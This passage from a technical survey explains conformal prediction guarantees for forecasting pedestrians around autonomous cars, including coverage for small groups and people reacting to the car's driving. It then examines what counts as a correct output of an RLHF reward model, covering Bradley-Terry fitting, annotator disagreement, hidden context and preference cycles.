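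Real groups overlap, since a running child may also be in a crowd or in the rain. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle this by requiring

E[f(input) × (C − 0.95)] = 0

for every function f in a chosen family, where C is 1 if the region contains the person and 0 if not. If f is always 1, this is marginal coverage. If f is 1 for children and 0 for everyone else, it is coverage of children. A randomised version of their method achieves exactly 95% in every listed group. The simpler version never falls below 95%, but it may exceed it by up to

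(number of groups) / ((n + 1) × the group's share),

where n is the number of calibration cases. With 20 groups, a 2% share and about 10,000 cases, this is 10 percentage points, so the bound doesn't rule out regions that cover everything. With 100,000 cases it is 1 point.

A car may not be able to tell whether a pedestrian is a child. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows fractional membership in groups defined by unobserved attributes, so a pedestrian could count as 70% child. A more direct solution is to define the groups by what people did. Vovk tested this on a spam filter with a target error rate of 5%. Ordinary calibration gave error rates of 3.6% for genuine email and 9.1% for spam, while calibrating separately for each class gave 5.1% and 5.2%.

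At the kerb, the engineer would calibrate separately on people who crossed and people who waited. The region for a new pedestrian would include crossing unless crossing looked less plausible for her than it had for about 95% of the recorded people who crossed. The region would then no longer exclude crossing just because few people cross. But if the forecaster can't distinguish people who will cross from people who will wait, nearly every region will include crossing and the car will keep slowing down.

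### When the groups are too small

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, had less success with small groups. They predicted how 4,591 Americans would rate the future impact of AI on a five-point scale, and divided the respondents by race and education into 12 groups with between 32 and 355 calibration cases. With one threshold for everyone and a 90% coverage target, the gap in coverage between the best- and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points over 100 random splits of the data. Using a separate threshold for each group widened the average gap to 14.7 points. Rafe and Das conclude that simple group-specific calibration does not reliably fix uneven coverage.

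The gap exaggerates the problem. The groups in each test set were about as small as those used for calibration, so sampling error alone would produce a gap of more than 10 points even if every group's true coverage were 90%. Averaged over the 100 splits, the single threshold's coverage ranged from 86.7% to 92.3% across groups. Separate thresholds raised coverage for the worst-covered group, Black college graduates, from 86.7% to 92.5%, which meets the theorem's 90% guarantee for that group.

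The theorem doesn't guarantee reliable coverage from any one calibration. With 32 cases, a group's actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 5 points across calibration sets. Rafe and Das also tried moving each group's threshold part of the way towards the overall one. This reduced the average gap slightly, to 13.3 points, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for each group.

### Regions for different driving scenarios

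Traffic researchers often group cases by scenario. In *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calibrated regions separately for four kinds of driving in the nuPlan recordings, predicting up to 8 seconds ahead. The areas in the table are averages over time steps and modes.

| Scenario | Coverage, 80% target | Coverage, 90% target | Coverage, 95% target | Area at 95% target |
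|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 91.1% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 530 m² |
| "Roundabout" | 84.8% | 92.8% | 96.5% | 390 m² |
| Intersection | 83.0% | 91.6% | 95.8% | 1,310 m² |
| Lane change | 82.7% | 88.3% | 93.7% | 660 m² |

Coverage for lane changes fell short of the two higher targets. The regions may be too small because the calibration score uses the best predicted mode separately for each direction and time step, whereas the coverage test requires a single mode to be right throughout. The group labels need checking, because the "roundabout" recordings are of pick-up and drop-off areas. The regions at intersections are so large that a car could hardly end up outside them.

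Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured what happens when calibration leaves out a scenario. Their simple forecaster assumed constant speed and direction for 6 seconds. A radius calibrated to cover 90% of vehicles driving straight was 20.3 metres, but it covered only 66.9% of turning vehicles. Methods that allow for a stated amount of change from the calibration data restored coverage with radii of 30 to 37 metres, but someone had to choose that amount. An engineer could have calibrated directly on turning vehicles and found that covering 90% of them takes a radius of about 29.7 metres.

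Another option is to require coverage among people with similar tracks instead of using scenario labels. Lei and Wasserman divide the space of inputs into small cells and calibrate within each. A lone pedestrian's track has 16 coordinates, so splitting each coordinate in two gives 65,536 cells, which need more than 1.2 million recordings at 19 per cell. Gibbs and colleagues can instead use smooth weights for f, so that people with similar tracks count more than others. Their guarantee is exact for a limited list of such weightings and approximate for richer families, where they can estimate the error.

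Barber and colleagues consider every ball of similar inputs that contains at least a given share of the population. Their theorem gives reasonably sized regions only if the number of recordings n is much larger than (d + 1) × (ln n)² / share, where d is the number of coordinates. For a lone pedestrian and a 2% share, n must be well above 115,000, leaving aside an unspecified constant. A large company could collect that many recordings, but grouping people by similar tracks may miss important differences between them, since an adult and a child can have identical tracks until the child starts to run.

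### What robustness certificates offer the individual

A robustness certificate based on a proof applies to one particular input, so it holds for the forecast of a running child's path however unusual she is. It limits how much the forecast can change when the input changes within a set bound, but not how far the forecast can be from where she actually goes.

Combining the certificate with a conformal region still does not give a guarantee for each person, because the region's 95% coverage is an average over people. To guarantee something about each person's behaviour, an engineer has to make an assumption that holds for everyone, such as a maximum speed.

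### How fine the groups must be

The most direct way to tell which groups need separate calibration is to compare their forecast errors. Long and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the error in Boston and Singapore was 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other, so calibrating each city separately would have achieved little with their forecaster. The 90th percentile was 29.7 metres for turning vehicles and 20.2 for those driving straight, so manoeuvre clearly mattered. A forecaster that anticipates turns might show the opposite pattern, so engineers should repeat the comparison whenever they change the forecaster.

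Detecting a difference in coverage also requires enough test cases. Among 100 running children, 95% coverage would produce about 5 misses and 85% coverage about 15, a difference that is usually easy to detect. Among 20 children, the expected numbers of misses are 1 and 3, so the test would often be inconclusive.

The required coverage can also depend on the consequences of a miss. Vovk notes that different kinds of case may deserve different error rates. An engineer might accept 95% coverage for adults walking along the pavement but want 99% for children near the road. Guaranteeing 99% would take at least 99 recorded children, compared with 19 for 95%.

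Rare dangerous behaviour is the hardest case, because its absence from the calibration data is only weak evidence that it won't occur. If none of 2,000 recordings shows a child running out, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, at 95% confidence. At a junction used by 10,000 pedestrians a day, that would mean up to 15 children running out each day. Rafe and Das propose setting a minimum group size in advance and merging smaller groups into broader ones, but the smaller groups then lose their separate guarantees. An engineer who wants a separate 95% region for children but has recorded fewer than 19 of them has to collect more recordings or assume a limit on how fast a child can run.

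## Whether a guarantee survives people reacting to the system

Calibrating separately for children protects them only if the children the car meets behave like the ones in the recordings. The car's own driving can change how they behave. Suppose an engineer records pedestrians around a car that leaves no safety margin, and uses the forecaster's errors on those recordings to set the size of the prediction regions. When the car starts avoiding those regions, it brakes earlier and passes farther from the kerb. Some pedestrians who would have waited for the old car now step out in front of the new one, so the recordings no longer describe them. New recordings would give new regions, which would change the driving again.

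*Who Moved My Distribution?* calls this endogenous distribution shift, meaning a change in people's behaviour caused by the system that predicts it. The paper adapts ideas from performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for predictive models that influence the outcomes they predict. A car's forecast can influence a pedestrian only through actions she sees, such as the car slowing down.

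In symbols, the response distribution is no longer a fixed D but D(π), where π is the car's driving policy. Calibration under the old policy establishes that

Pr(the person is inside the region) ≥ 1 − δ for a person drawn from D(π_old),

while the car needs the same statement for D(π_new). Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, make the dependence explicit. In their model, a pedestrian's next position depends on her current position, the car's position and controls, and a random term for her intentions. Her behaviour can therefore change with the car's driving even if her intentions don't.

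### When recalibration settles

Suppose each recalibration sets the radius to 0.6 metres plus 0.4 times its previous value. A car with no margin would need a radius of 0.6 metres, and each extra metre of margin makes the prediction errors 0.4 metres larger, perhaps because some people step out when the car drives cautiously. The radius settles at 1.0 metre, the solution of r = 0.6 + 0.4r. If the factor were 1.1 instead of 0.4, the radius would grow without limit.

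A larger margin could also make people easier to predict, for instance if they no longer have to jump out of the way. The third column shows such a case, which also settles at 1.0 metre.

| Round | 0.6 + 0.4r, starting at 0 | 0.6 + 0.4r, starting at 2 m | 1.4 − 0.4r, starting at 2 m | 0.6 + 1.1r, starting at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 m | 1.40 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |
| 2 | 0.84 m | 1.16 m | 1.16 m | 1.26 m |
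| 3 | 0.94 m | 1.06 m | 0.94 m | 1.99 m |
| 4 | 0.97 m | 1.03 m | 1.03 m | 2.78 m |

When a car uses the radius in one row, it needs the radius in the next row. The regions in the first column are therefore too small at every round, even though the process converges. Those in the second column are always slightly too large, and those in the third alternate between too small and too large.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* gives a general condition under which repeated recalibration converges. One constant limits how much the radius changes when the response distribution changes, and another limits how much the response distribution changes when the radius does. If their product is below 1, recalibration converges to a single stable distribution, where the regions have the promised coverage at each prediction step. The theorem gives no guarantee for the rounds before convergence.

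The first constant can be far larger than 1 at the kerb, although the paper argues that it is at most 1 under mild assumptions. If the forecaster predicts waiting and 4% of people cross, the 95th percentile of its errors is at most half a metre. If 6% cross, it is more than 5 metres. The paper measures change by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Going from 4% to 6% moves 2% of people by 5.76 metres, an average of about 12 centimetres across everyone, so the radius changes about 40 times as much as the distribution.

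The experiments used simulated vehicles that avoid one another. With two vehicles, only one used prediction regions, and with three, all of them did.

| Vehicles and method | Positions outside the regions | Collisions | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, no regions | – | 43% | 57% |
| Two, one calibration | 0.3% (target 15%) | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two, repeated calibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
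| Two, repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three, no regions | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three, one calibration | 40.4% (target 10%) | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three, repeated calibration | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three, repeated calibration and retraining | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

A single calibration gave regions that were much too large with two vehicles, which sometimes deadlocked as a result, and much too small with three. An engineer therefore can't assume that ignoring reactions will make a system too cautious or not cautious enough.

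With three vehicles, repeated calibration without retraining slightly missed its target. The radii also started changing again in further rounds, so the fixed point was unstable. The procedure stops when the radii change by less than a set amount, but this case shows that a small change is weak evidence that the process has settled.

Moving the radius only part of the way to its new value, typically 80% or 90%, helps steady the process when the radius overshoots. If the factor is −1.1, moving 80% of the way changes it to 0.2 − 0.88 = −0.68, and the process converges. If the factor is +1.1, it becomes 1.08, and the radius still grows without limit.

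### Simulating the reaction before driving

A robot could try to predict people's reactions before it moves. In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the robot first plans a path as if its forecasts were exact. It then simulates a crowd reacting to that plan, calibrates its prediction regions on the simulated errors and plans again. It can repeat this several times before taking a step.

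The guarantee requires the loop to converge, meaning that the last plan produces the same human behaviour as the one before. It also requires the planner to find a path that avoids the regions. The robot then stays clear of all N people for T steps with probability at least

1 − δ × N × T.

The main test used a δ of 5% with 10 people and 5 steps, so the bound is 1 − (10 × 5 × 0.05) = −1.5, which guarantees nothing. A 95% guarantee would need regions with 99.9% coverage for each person at each step. The paper also gives a bound of 75% for one person's whole five-step path.

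When the robot carried out five steps before replanning, measured coverage of these paths was 93%, against 85% for regions calibrated on a crowd without a robot. The robot also reached its goal in 11.1 seconds instead of 11.4, but it succeeded in 98 of 100 runs, against 99 for the simpler method. Better coverage didn't produce a measurable gain in safety. Even the simpler method's coverage was well above the 75% bound, so this crowd's reactions were too mild to break it.

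Huang, Ji and colleagues found that one round of simulation worked as well as ten, which they attribute to using the same crowd model, ORCA, for both the robot's internal simulation and the test. They expect to need more rounds with real people. But more rounds can't correct a simulator that reacts differently from people, because the loop would converge on the simulator's behaviour. The guarantee therefore depends on the simulator, a second predictor of people that would need validation.

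### Adding a margin for the reaction

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues don't need to know how people will react, only a limit on how much. They drive in episodes. In each one, the car repeats the same plan many times, and the engineer calibrates a radius q from the recorded errors. The radius for the next episode must satisfy

r_new ≥ q + L × (largest change in the car's controls),

where L is the farthest that a person's path can move for each unit of change in the controls, with her intentions held fixed. This is adversarially robust conformal prediction, which normally allows for an attacker who alters the data by a limited amount. Here the change of plan takes the attacker's place.

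The new plan depends on r_new, so r_new affects both sides of the inequality. A computer can search for the smallest radius that works. If there is also a limit on how much the plan changes for each metre of radius, the two limits multiply to a single number κ. When q is smaller than the old radius, the answer is then

r_new = (q + κ × r_old) / (1 + κ).

In the table's third column, a car using a 2-metre radius calibrates and gets a new radius of 0.6 metres. Once it used 0.6 metres, it would need 1.16 metres. With κ = 0.4, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.8)/1.4 = 1.0 metre, which is the radius the car needs when it uses 1.0 metre.

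This guarantee is stronger than the previous two because it covers every episode, whether or not the process settles. If the first radius is known to be safe and the planner finds a path, then with confidence 1 − β over the calibration data, the next plan is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The confidence applies to each episode separately, so at 95% confidence, the probability of safety could fall below 1 − δ in about one in 20 episodes.

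The proof that the radius converges requires κ to be below 1/3. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the radius also converges in the example with κ = 0.4.

The method was tested with δ = 10% and β = 5% in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian. By design, the forecaster left out the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. The robust method kept coverage at its 90% target, and its radius settled at about 0.78. Recalibrating without the extra margin gave almost no coverage in the early episodes, though coverage recovered later. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54, which never provided adequate coverage.

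In the second simulation, one quadcopter flew among five others, with κ set to 0.6. The radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 metre, and coverage stayed above 90%. But every method in the comparison, including those without the extra margin, avoided all collisions. The researchers explain that the other quadcopters had learned to fly among cooperative neighbours and so reacted little to changes in the policy.

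The method requires the car to drive each new plan many times. With these values of δ and β, the calibration formula gives a finite radius only with at least 150 drives per plan, and the pedestrian simulation used 1,000. The theorem also treats a plan as a fixed sequence of controls. This suits a test track or a shuttle route better than ordinary driving, where no two encounters start in the same way.

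*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams of cooperating robots that calibrate by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Robots in the same mission affect each other, so each mission supplies only one score for each type of robot, such as the fourth-smallest error among five. For each type, the next mission is guaranteed to meet its requirement with probability at least 1 − δ, with a stated confidence over the calibration missions. The guarantee assumes a limit on how much the score changes when the safety margins change.

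For drones carrying a shared load, Cherenson and Panagou derived this limit from the drones' control equations and assumed bounds on disturbances. They checked it by simulating the same mission twice with different margins, and every measured change was below the limit. Coverage was 99.9% for light drones and 96.1% for heavy ones, against a target of 90%. In a separate test on flying and driving in formation, coverage fell below the target without the term for reactions. That test used limits of 9.4 and 10.3, which they state without deriving. With limits this high, a margin shrinks slowly, because each update can remove less than a tenth of the apparent excess.

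### Promising only a long-run average

Adaptive conformal methods don't need to limit people's reactions, because they adjust the radius after every observation, as in Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*. With a target miss rate of 5% and a step size η of 1 metre, the radius grows by 95 centimetres after each miss and shrinks by 5 centimetres after each hit, so 19 hits cancel one miss.

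If no error can exceed B, the fraction of misses in any run of W steps is at most

δ + (B + η)/(ηW).

The proof relies only on counting steps. Too many misses would push the radius above B, where no further miss is possible. With η equal to a tenth of B, which is roughly the paper's setting, and a target miss rate of 5%, the bound on the actual miss rate is 16% over 100 steps and 6.1% over 1,000.

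The guarantee holds for any sequence of errors, including errors caused by people reacting to the robot, provided the robot soon finds out whether each forecast was right. If the robot's actions affect its later observations, the paper also assumes that the policy is "eventually safe", meaning that after the radius has been large for long enough, the robot's error rate drops below the target, for example because the robot has slowed down.

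The test used a simulated highway, where the car trained at up to 30 m/s and then faced a limit of 50 m/s. Runs lasted at most 40 seconds. The car drove for 34.9 seconds on average when it switched to a cautious policy at high predicted risk, compared with 13.3 seconds under a fast policy. Much of the gain came from driving more slowly, at 25 m/s instead of 36 m/s, but the switching policy was still faster than rival methods with the same collision frequency.

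A limit on the long-run average miss rate gives little protection to any one pedestrian. Over 1,000 steps of 0.1 seconds, a 5% miss rate allows 50 misses, and all 50 could fall in the same five seconds, when somebody steps out. The prediction region's radius grows only after a forecast has failed. A useless method could even meet the target exactly by repeatedly drawing an infinite region 19 times and then an empty one.

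CoCoNav, the crowd-navigation system by Guo and colleagues, adds a second correction that depends on the running total of misses. If the total gets too far above the target, the region becomes infinite until the total falls. This correction produces the slowly shrinking term in CoCoNav's bound. If the constant that controls it is 1, the term is still 23 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 11 points after a million. The paper's results tables leave out how often the robot had no certified action, so readers can't calculate the full bound for those runs.

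In all nine simulated settings, with 4 to 12 pedestrians, CoCoNav reached its goal in at least 80% of runs and collided in at most 10%. An older adaptive planner drew such large regions that it sometimes failed to arrive in time. But each setting had only ten runs, so even zero collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%.

### How anyone could know the limit on people's reactions

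For robots, engineers can derive the limit from the control software, as Cherenson and Panagou do. Nobody has the equations for a pedestrian.

Even with equations, the limit can be too large to be useful. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula for L that grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Their simulated pedestrian never moves faster than 1.5 m/s, apart from small random movements. Yet over 50 steps, or five seconds, the formula allows for a 1 m/s change in the car's speed moving her by about 190 metres, even if she and the car never come within 0.8 metres of each other.

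They therefore suggest estimating the limit by trying a range of radii and measuring how steeply the plans and people's paths change from one radius to the next. Under certain conditions, this gives a valid upper limit at a stated confidence level. A researcher running a simulation can replay the same pedestrian with the same random intentions and a different car, but on a street each person meets the car once, and nobody can observe what she would have done if it had driven differently.

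There may be no finite limit on how large a person's reaction is relative to the change that caused it. Suppose a pedestrian crosses only if the car is at least 4 seconds away. If the car is 40 metres away and travelling at 10.1 m/s, she waits. At 9.9 m/s, she crosses and ends up 5.76 metres from where she would have stood. The closer the two speeds are to her threshold of 10 m/s, the larger the change in her position is relative to the change in speed. This undermines the safety guarantee as well as the proof of convergence.

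For pedestrians at the kerb, a limit on how many people change their behaviour would work better than a limit on how far each person moves. If a new policy changes what 3% of pedestrians do, coverage can fall by at most 3 percentage points, from 95% to 92%, however far those people walk. An engineer can measure the resulting coverage directly, even though nobody can identify the 3%.

### What a field test would have to measure

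All the coverage figures in this section come from simulated people, vehicles or robots. Guo and colleagues also ran CoCoNav on a four-legged robot with cameras that tracked real pedestrians, but they report no success or collision rates from those runs. Simulated crowds tend to react smoothly and try to avoid collisions, so they are a poor test of whether a guarantee holds around pedestrians who misjudge a gap or take advantage of a cautious car.

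A field test could assign driving policies to encounters at random, for example with margins of 1.0 and 1.4 metres, and fix the prediction regions in advance. Comparing the two groups would show how much the policy affects coverage. Detecting a drop from 95% to 92% would take about 1,050 encounters with each policy, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. People who cross together influence each other, so a group should count as one encounter, just as Cherenson and Panagou count a whole mission as one score.

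Randomising single encounters would miss slower changes in pedestrians' behaviour. If pedestrians learn over several months that these cars always yield, they may step out in front of all of them, whatever margin a particular car uses. To measure this, researchers would have to assign policies to whole neighbourhoods and record for months both how often the predictions were wrong and how close the cars came to people.

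### Whether robustness certificates and worst-case sets avoid the problem

A robustness certificate describes only the network, so it can remain valid even when people's reactions to the system make the network's predictions wrong. For example, a forecaster might predict a 30% chance that a pedestrian will cross, and that prediction could become wrong for everyone who has learned that the car yields.

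Worst-case sets avoid the circularity. If nobody can move faster than 3 m/s, a region containing everywhere a pedestrian could reach stays valid under every driving policy. The limit must be high enough to cover people whom the car startles into running. The drawback is that the car may be unable to move, and people's reactions can make this worse. If pedestrians learn that the car stops whenever they approach the kerb, it will be safe but may never get through a busy street.

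The two approaches can work together, because a worst-case set can supply the safe first radius that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' method requires. For the pedestrian at the kerb, that radius is 14.4 metres. If errors follow the 0.6 + 0.4r rule and κ is 0.4, the radius under their formula comes within 10 centimetres of 1.0 metre after nine episodes, which require at least 1,350 runs. But the car needs a usable path at 14.4 metres, or it can't collect the first recordings.

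## What counts as a correct output of a reward model

A reward model outputs a score for an AI's response. Engineers can check a forecast of a pedestrian's path against a recording of where the pedestrian went, but no recording shows what the score should have been. Developers observe only choices, usually by asking an annotator which of two responses to the same prompt is better. They fit the scores to these choices, then train a language model to produce high-scoring responses, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

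### From choices to scores

The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r and assumes that

P(a person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Only the difference between the two scores affects the prediction, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 0.41 gives the higher-scoring response a 60% chance, and a difference of 1.1 gives it a 75% chance.

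A neural network computes the score from the prompt and the response. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −ln P(chosen response over rejected response). This negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, so if the data contain only one pair of responses, A and B, the best-fitting probability that a person chooses A is the fraction of people who chose it.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B. A model that only names a winner can match at most 60% of their choices, by always naming A. The exactly right output is a 60% probability that an annotator prefers A. A benchmark that counts how often the preferred response gets the higher score would give the same score to a model with that output and one that puts the probability at 99%.

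### Three meanings of "correct"

A reward model's output could be correct about what a particular annotator will choose, what a population prefers, or which response is actually better. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives an example in which these differ. A chatbot helps students apply to college, and its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content.

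Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and each lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20% have low incomes and each gain 20 units. A randomly chosen user has a 20% chance of preferring the grant information, but showing it to everyone increases the average benefit by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. A reward model that outputs 20% therefore predicts users' choices correctly, yet a chatbot trained on it would learn to leave the grant out.

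Collecting more comparisons would not help. If low-income users gained only 2 units, everyone would make the same choices, but showing the information would be worse by 0.4 units on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons, even with unlimited data. They prove that Bradley-Terry recovers this order if people's opinions vary independently and in the same way for every response, and a mild technical condition holds. The grant example violates the assumption about how opinions vary, because the grant matters far more to some users than to others.

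Even the 60% in the simpler example is ambiguous. It could mean that 60% of people always choose A and the rest never do, or that everyone chooses A 60% of the time. If the model's input identifies the annotator, the correct output is 0% or 100% in the first case and 60% in the second. As with pedestrians, the specification has to list the model's inputs.

### How often annotators agree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations behind two public datasets. Annotators disagreed about which response was better, with at least one having a strong preference, in 39% of all comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was only 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

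In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.89 for a newer dataset. However, they collected three to five annotations for each comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if even those differed widely. Filtering can create agreement by itself. If five annotators chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always match. The effect is smaller here because annotators used a six-point scale and some comparisons had only three annotations, but the 0.89 is still a poor guide to how often people agree. The filter also removes many of the comparisons for which the correct prediction is close to 50%.

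People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The calculation used for Park and colleagues' survey respondents puts the best possible match rate here between 68% and 80%. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

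Much of the disagreement between annotators is about taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that response length contributed to 38% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors contributed to 14% and 24%. For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word answer was better than a 53-word one. If 60% of people prefer the long answer, the correct prediction is 60%, and the other 40% shouldn't be treated as labelling errors.

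Standard reward models are too decisive when most annotators call a comparison a tie. In those cases, one leading model still gave its favoured response an average probability of 76%, compared with 84% when annotators agreed on a winner.

Some annotations may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A model that predicts ratings can handle this by outputting a wide distribution. But if the annotator has no preference, a model of what she prefers has no correct output.

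Averaging may not remove such inconsistencies. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

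### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as an annotator's income or the instructions she received. They prove that with hidden context, Bradley-Terry ranks responses by Borda count, a response's average probability of beating the others.

The reason is fairly simple. When the model fits as well as it can, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. Responses with higher scores always have higher predicted win rates, so the order of the scores must match the order of the observed win rates. (This assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often.)

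The result can be strange. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | People who choose the first | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score even though 60% of people prefer A to both B and C. The model was exactly right when the data contained only A and B. Adding C, which everybody considers worse than B, made the model rank A and B in the wrong order.

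This also rewards dishonesty. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would get the highest score.

What a population appears to prefer therefore depends on which responses the developer offers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found much more variety in their preferences than in the responses of 21 language models. When a model generated four responses in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, so annotators choosing among the four would usually be unable to show a preference for those values. Asking for four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

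One way to deal with hidden context is to give each response a distribution of scores. In the simplest version from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ indicates that people's opinions of the response differ.

Distributional models were tested on a dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The models were not given the instruction that applied. A standard model scored a harmful response above a safe one for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. With one kind of distributional model, scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced this to 13%. The distributional model's accuracy at judging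 helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains a similar model on the share of annotators who chose each response, information that a majority vote discards.

### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose three equal groups of people rank three responses from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's preferences are consistent.

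The three responses have the same average win rate, so Bradley-Terry gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. No other scores would be right either. A prediction of two-thirds requires a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69, so A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A, which is impossible because A would have to score higher than itself.

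Whether the equal scores are a mistake depends on the target. They mispredict people's choices by 17 percentage points. But if everyone gains 2 units from their favourite response, 1 from the next and 0 from the last, the three responses are equally good on average, and equal scores are correct. The model can even pass a calibration test if annotators see each pair in random order, because the response shown first then wins half the time, as predicted.

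A model can represent the cycle if it scores pairs instead of single responses, as in the general preference models that *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses. For example, it could place A, B and C at equal distances around a circle and predict that each beats the next one clockwise. A model that gives each response a mean and a standard deviation cannot represent the cycle, because the response with the higher mean always gets a probability above 50%.

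Even a model that predicts every pair correctly can't show why people disagree. If everyone answered each question at random, with the same two-to-one odds, the data would be the same as the data from the three groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot in general identify the types of annotator, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

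*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a set of scores can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Bradley-Terry may not find those scores even when they exist. The 60/40 example has no cycle, but the fitted model still ranks B above A.

They also prove that if each annotator draws a ranking at random and every ranking is possible, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, three responses and equally likely rankings, the chance of a cycle is only 1 in 18. Any cycle counts in the theorem, including one among three bad responses that a chatbot would never give.

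A related, more worrying theorem implies that there is probably no response that a majority prefers to every other. However, it assumes that no ranking is more than a fixed number of times as likely as another. Suppose 10 of 20 responses are correct. Only one in 184,756 rankings puts all the correct ones first, so under this assumption annotators would hardly ever rank them that way unless the permitted ratio was enormous. Real annotators probably agree much more than that about which responses are wrong.

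Researchers have measured cycles in the choices of AI judges, which developers also use to label preference data. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found that GPT-4o's judgments of long-form answers violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles as a sign of unreliable judgments and filters them out, but acknowledges that some are genuine. In the three-group example, such a filter would remove accurate data.

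### Requiring consistency by axiom

Another approach is to require consistent preferences from the start. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem of 1944 concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: a person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if she likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, then she likes p at least as much as r.
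- Continuity: if q ranks between p and r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.
- Independence: mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one she prefers.

If her preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its scale.

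*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises this theorem in Lean 4, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. The proof assumes that a person satisfies the axioms, and Li acknowledges that people violate one of them, independence, in some experiments. Ordinary preference data cannot test independence or continuity, because annotators compare fixed responses instead of lotteries.

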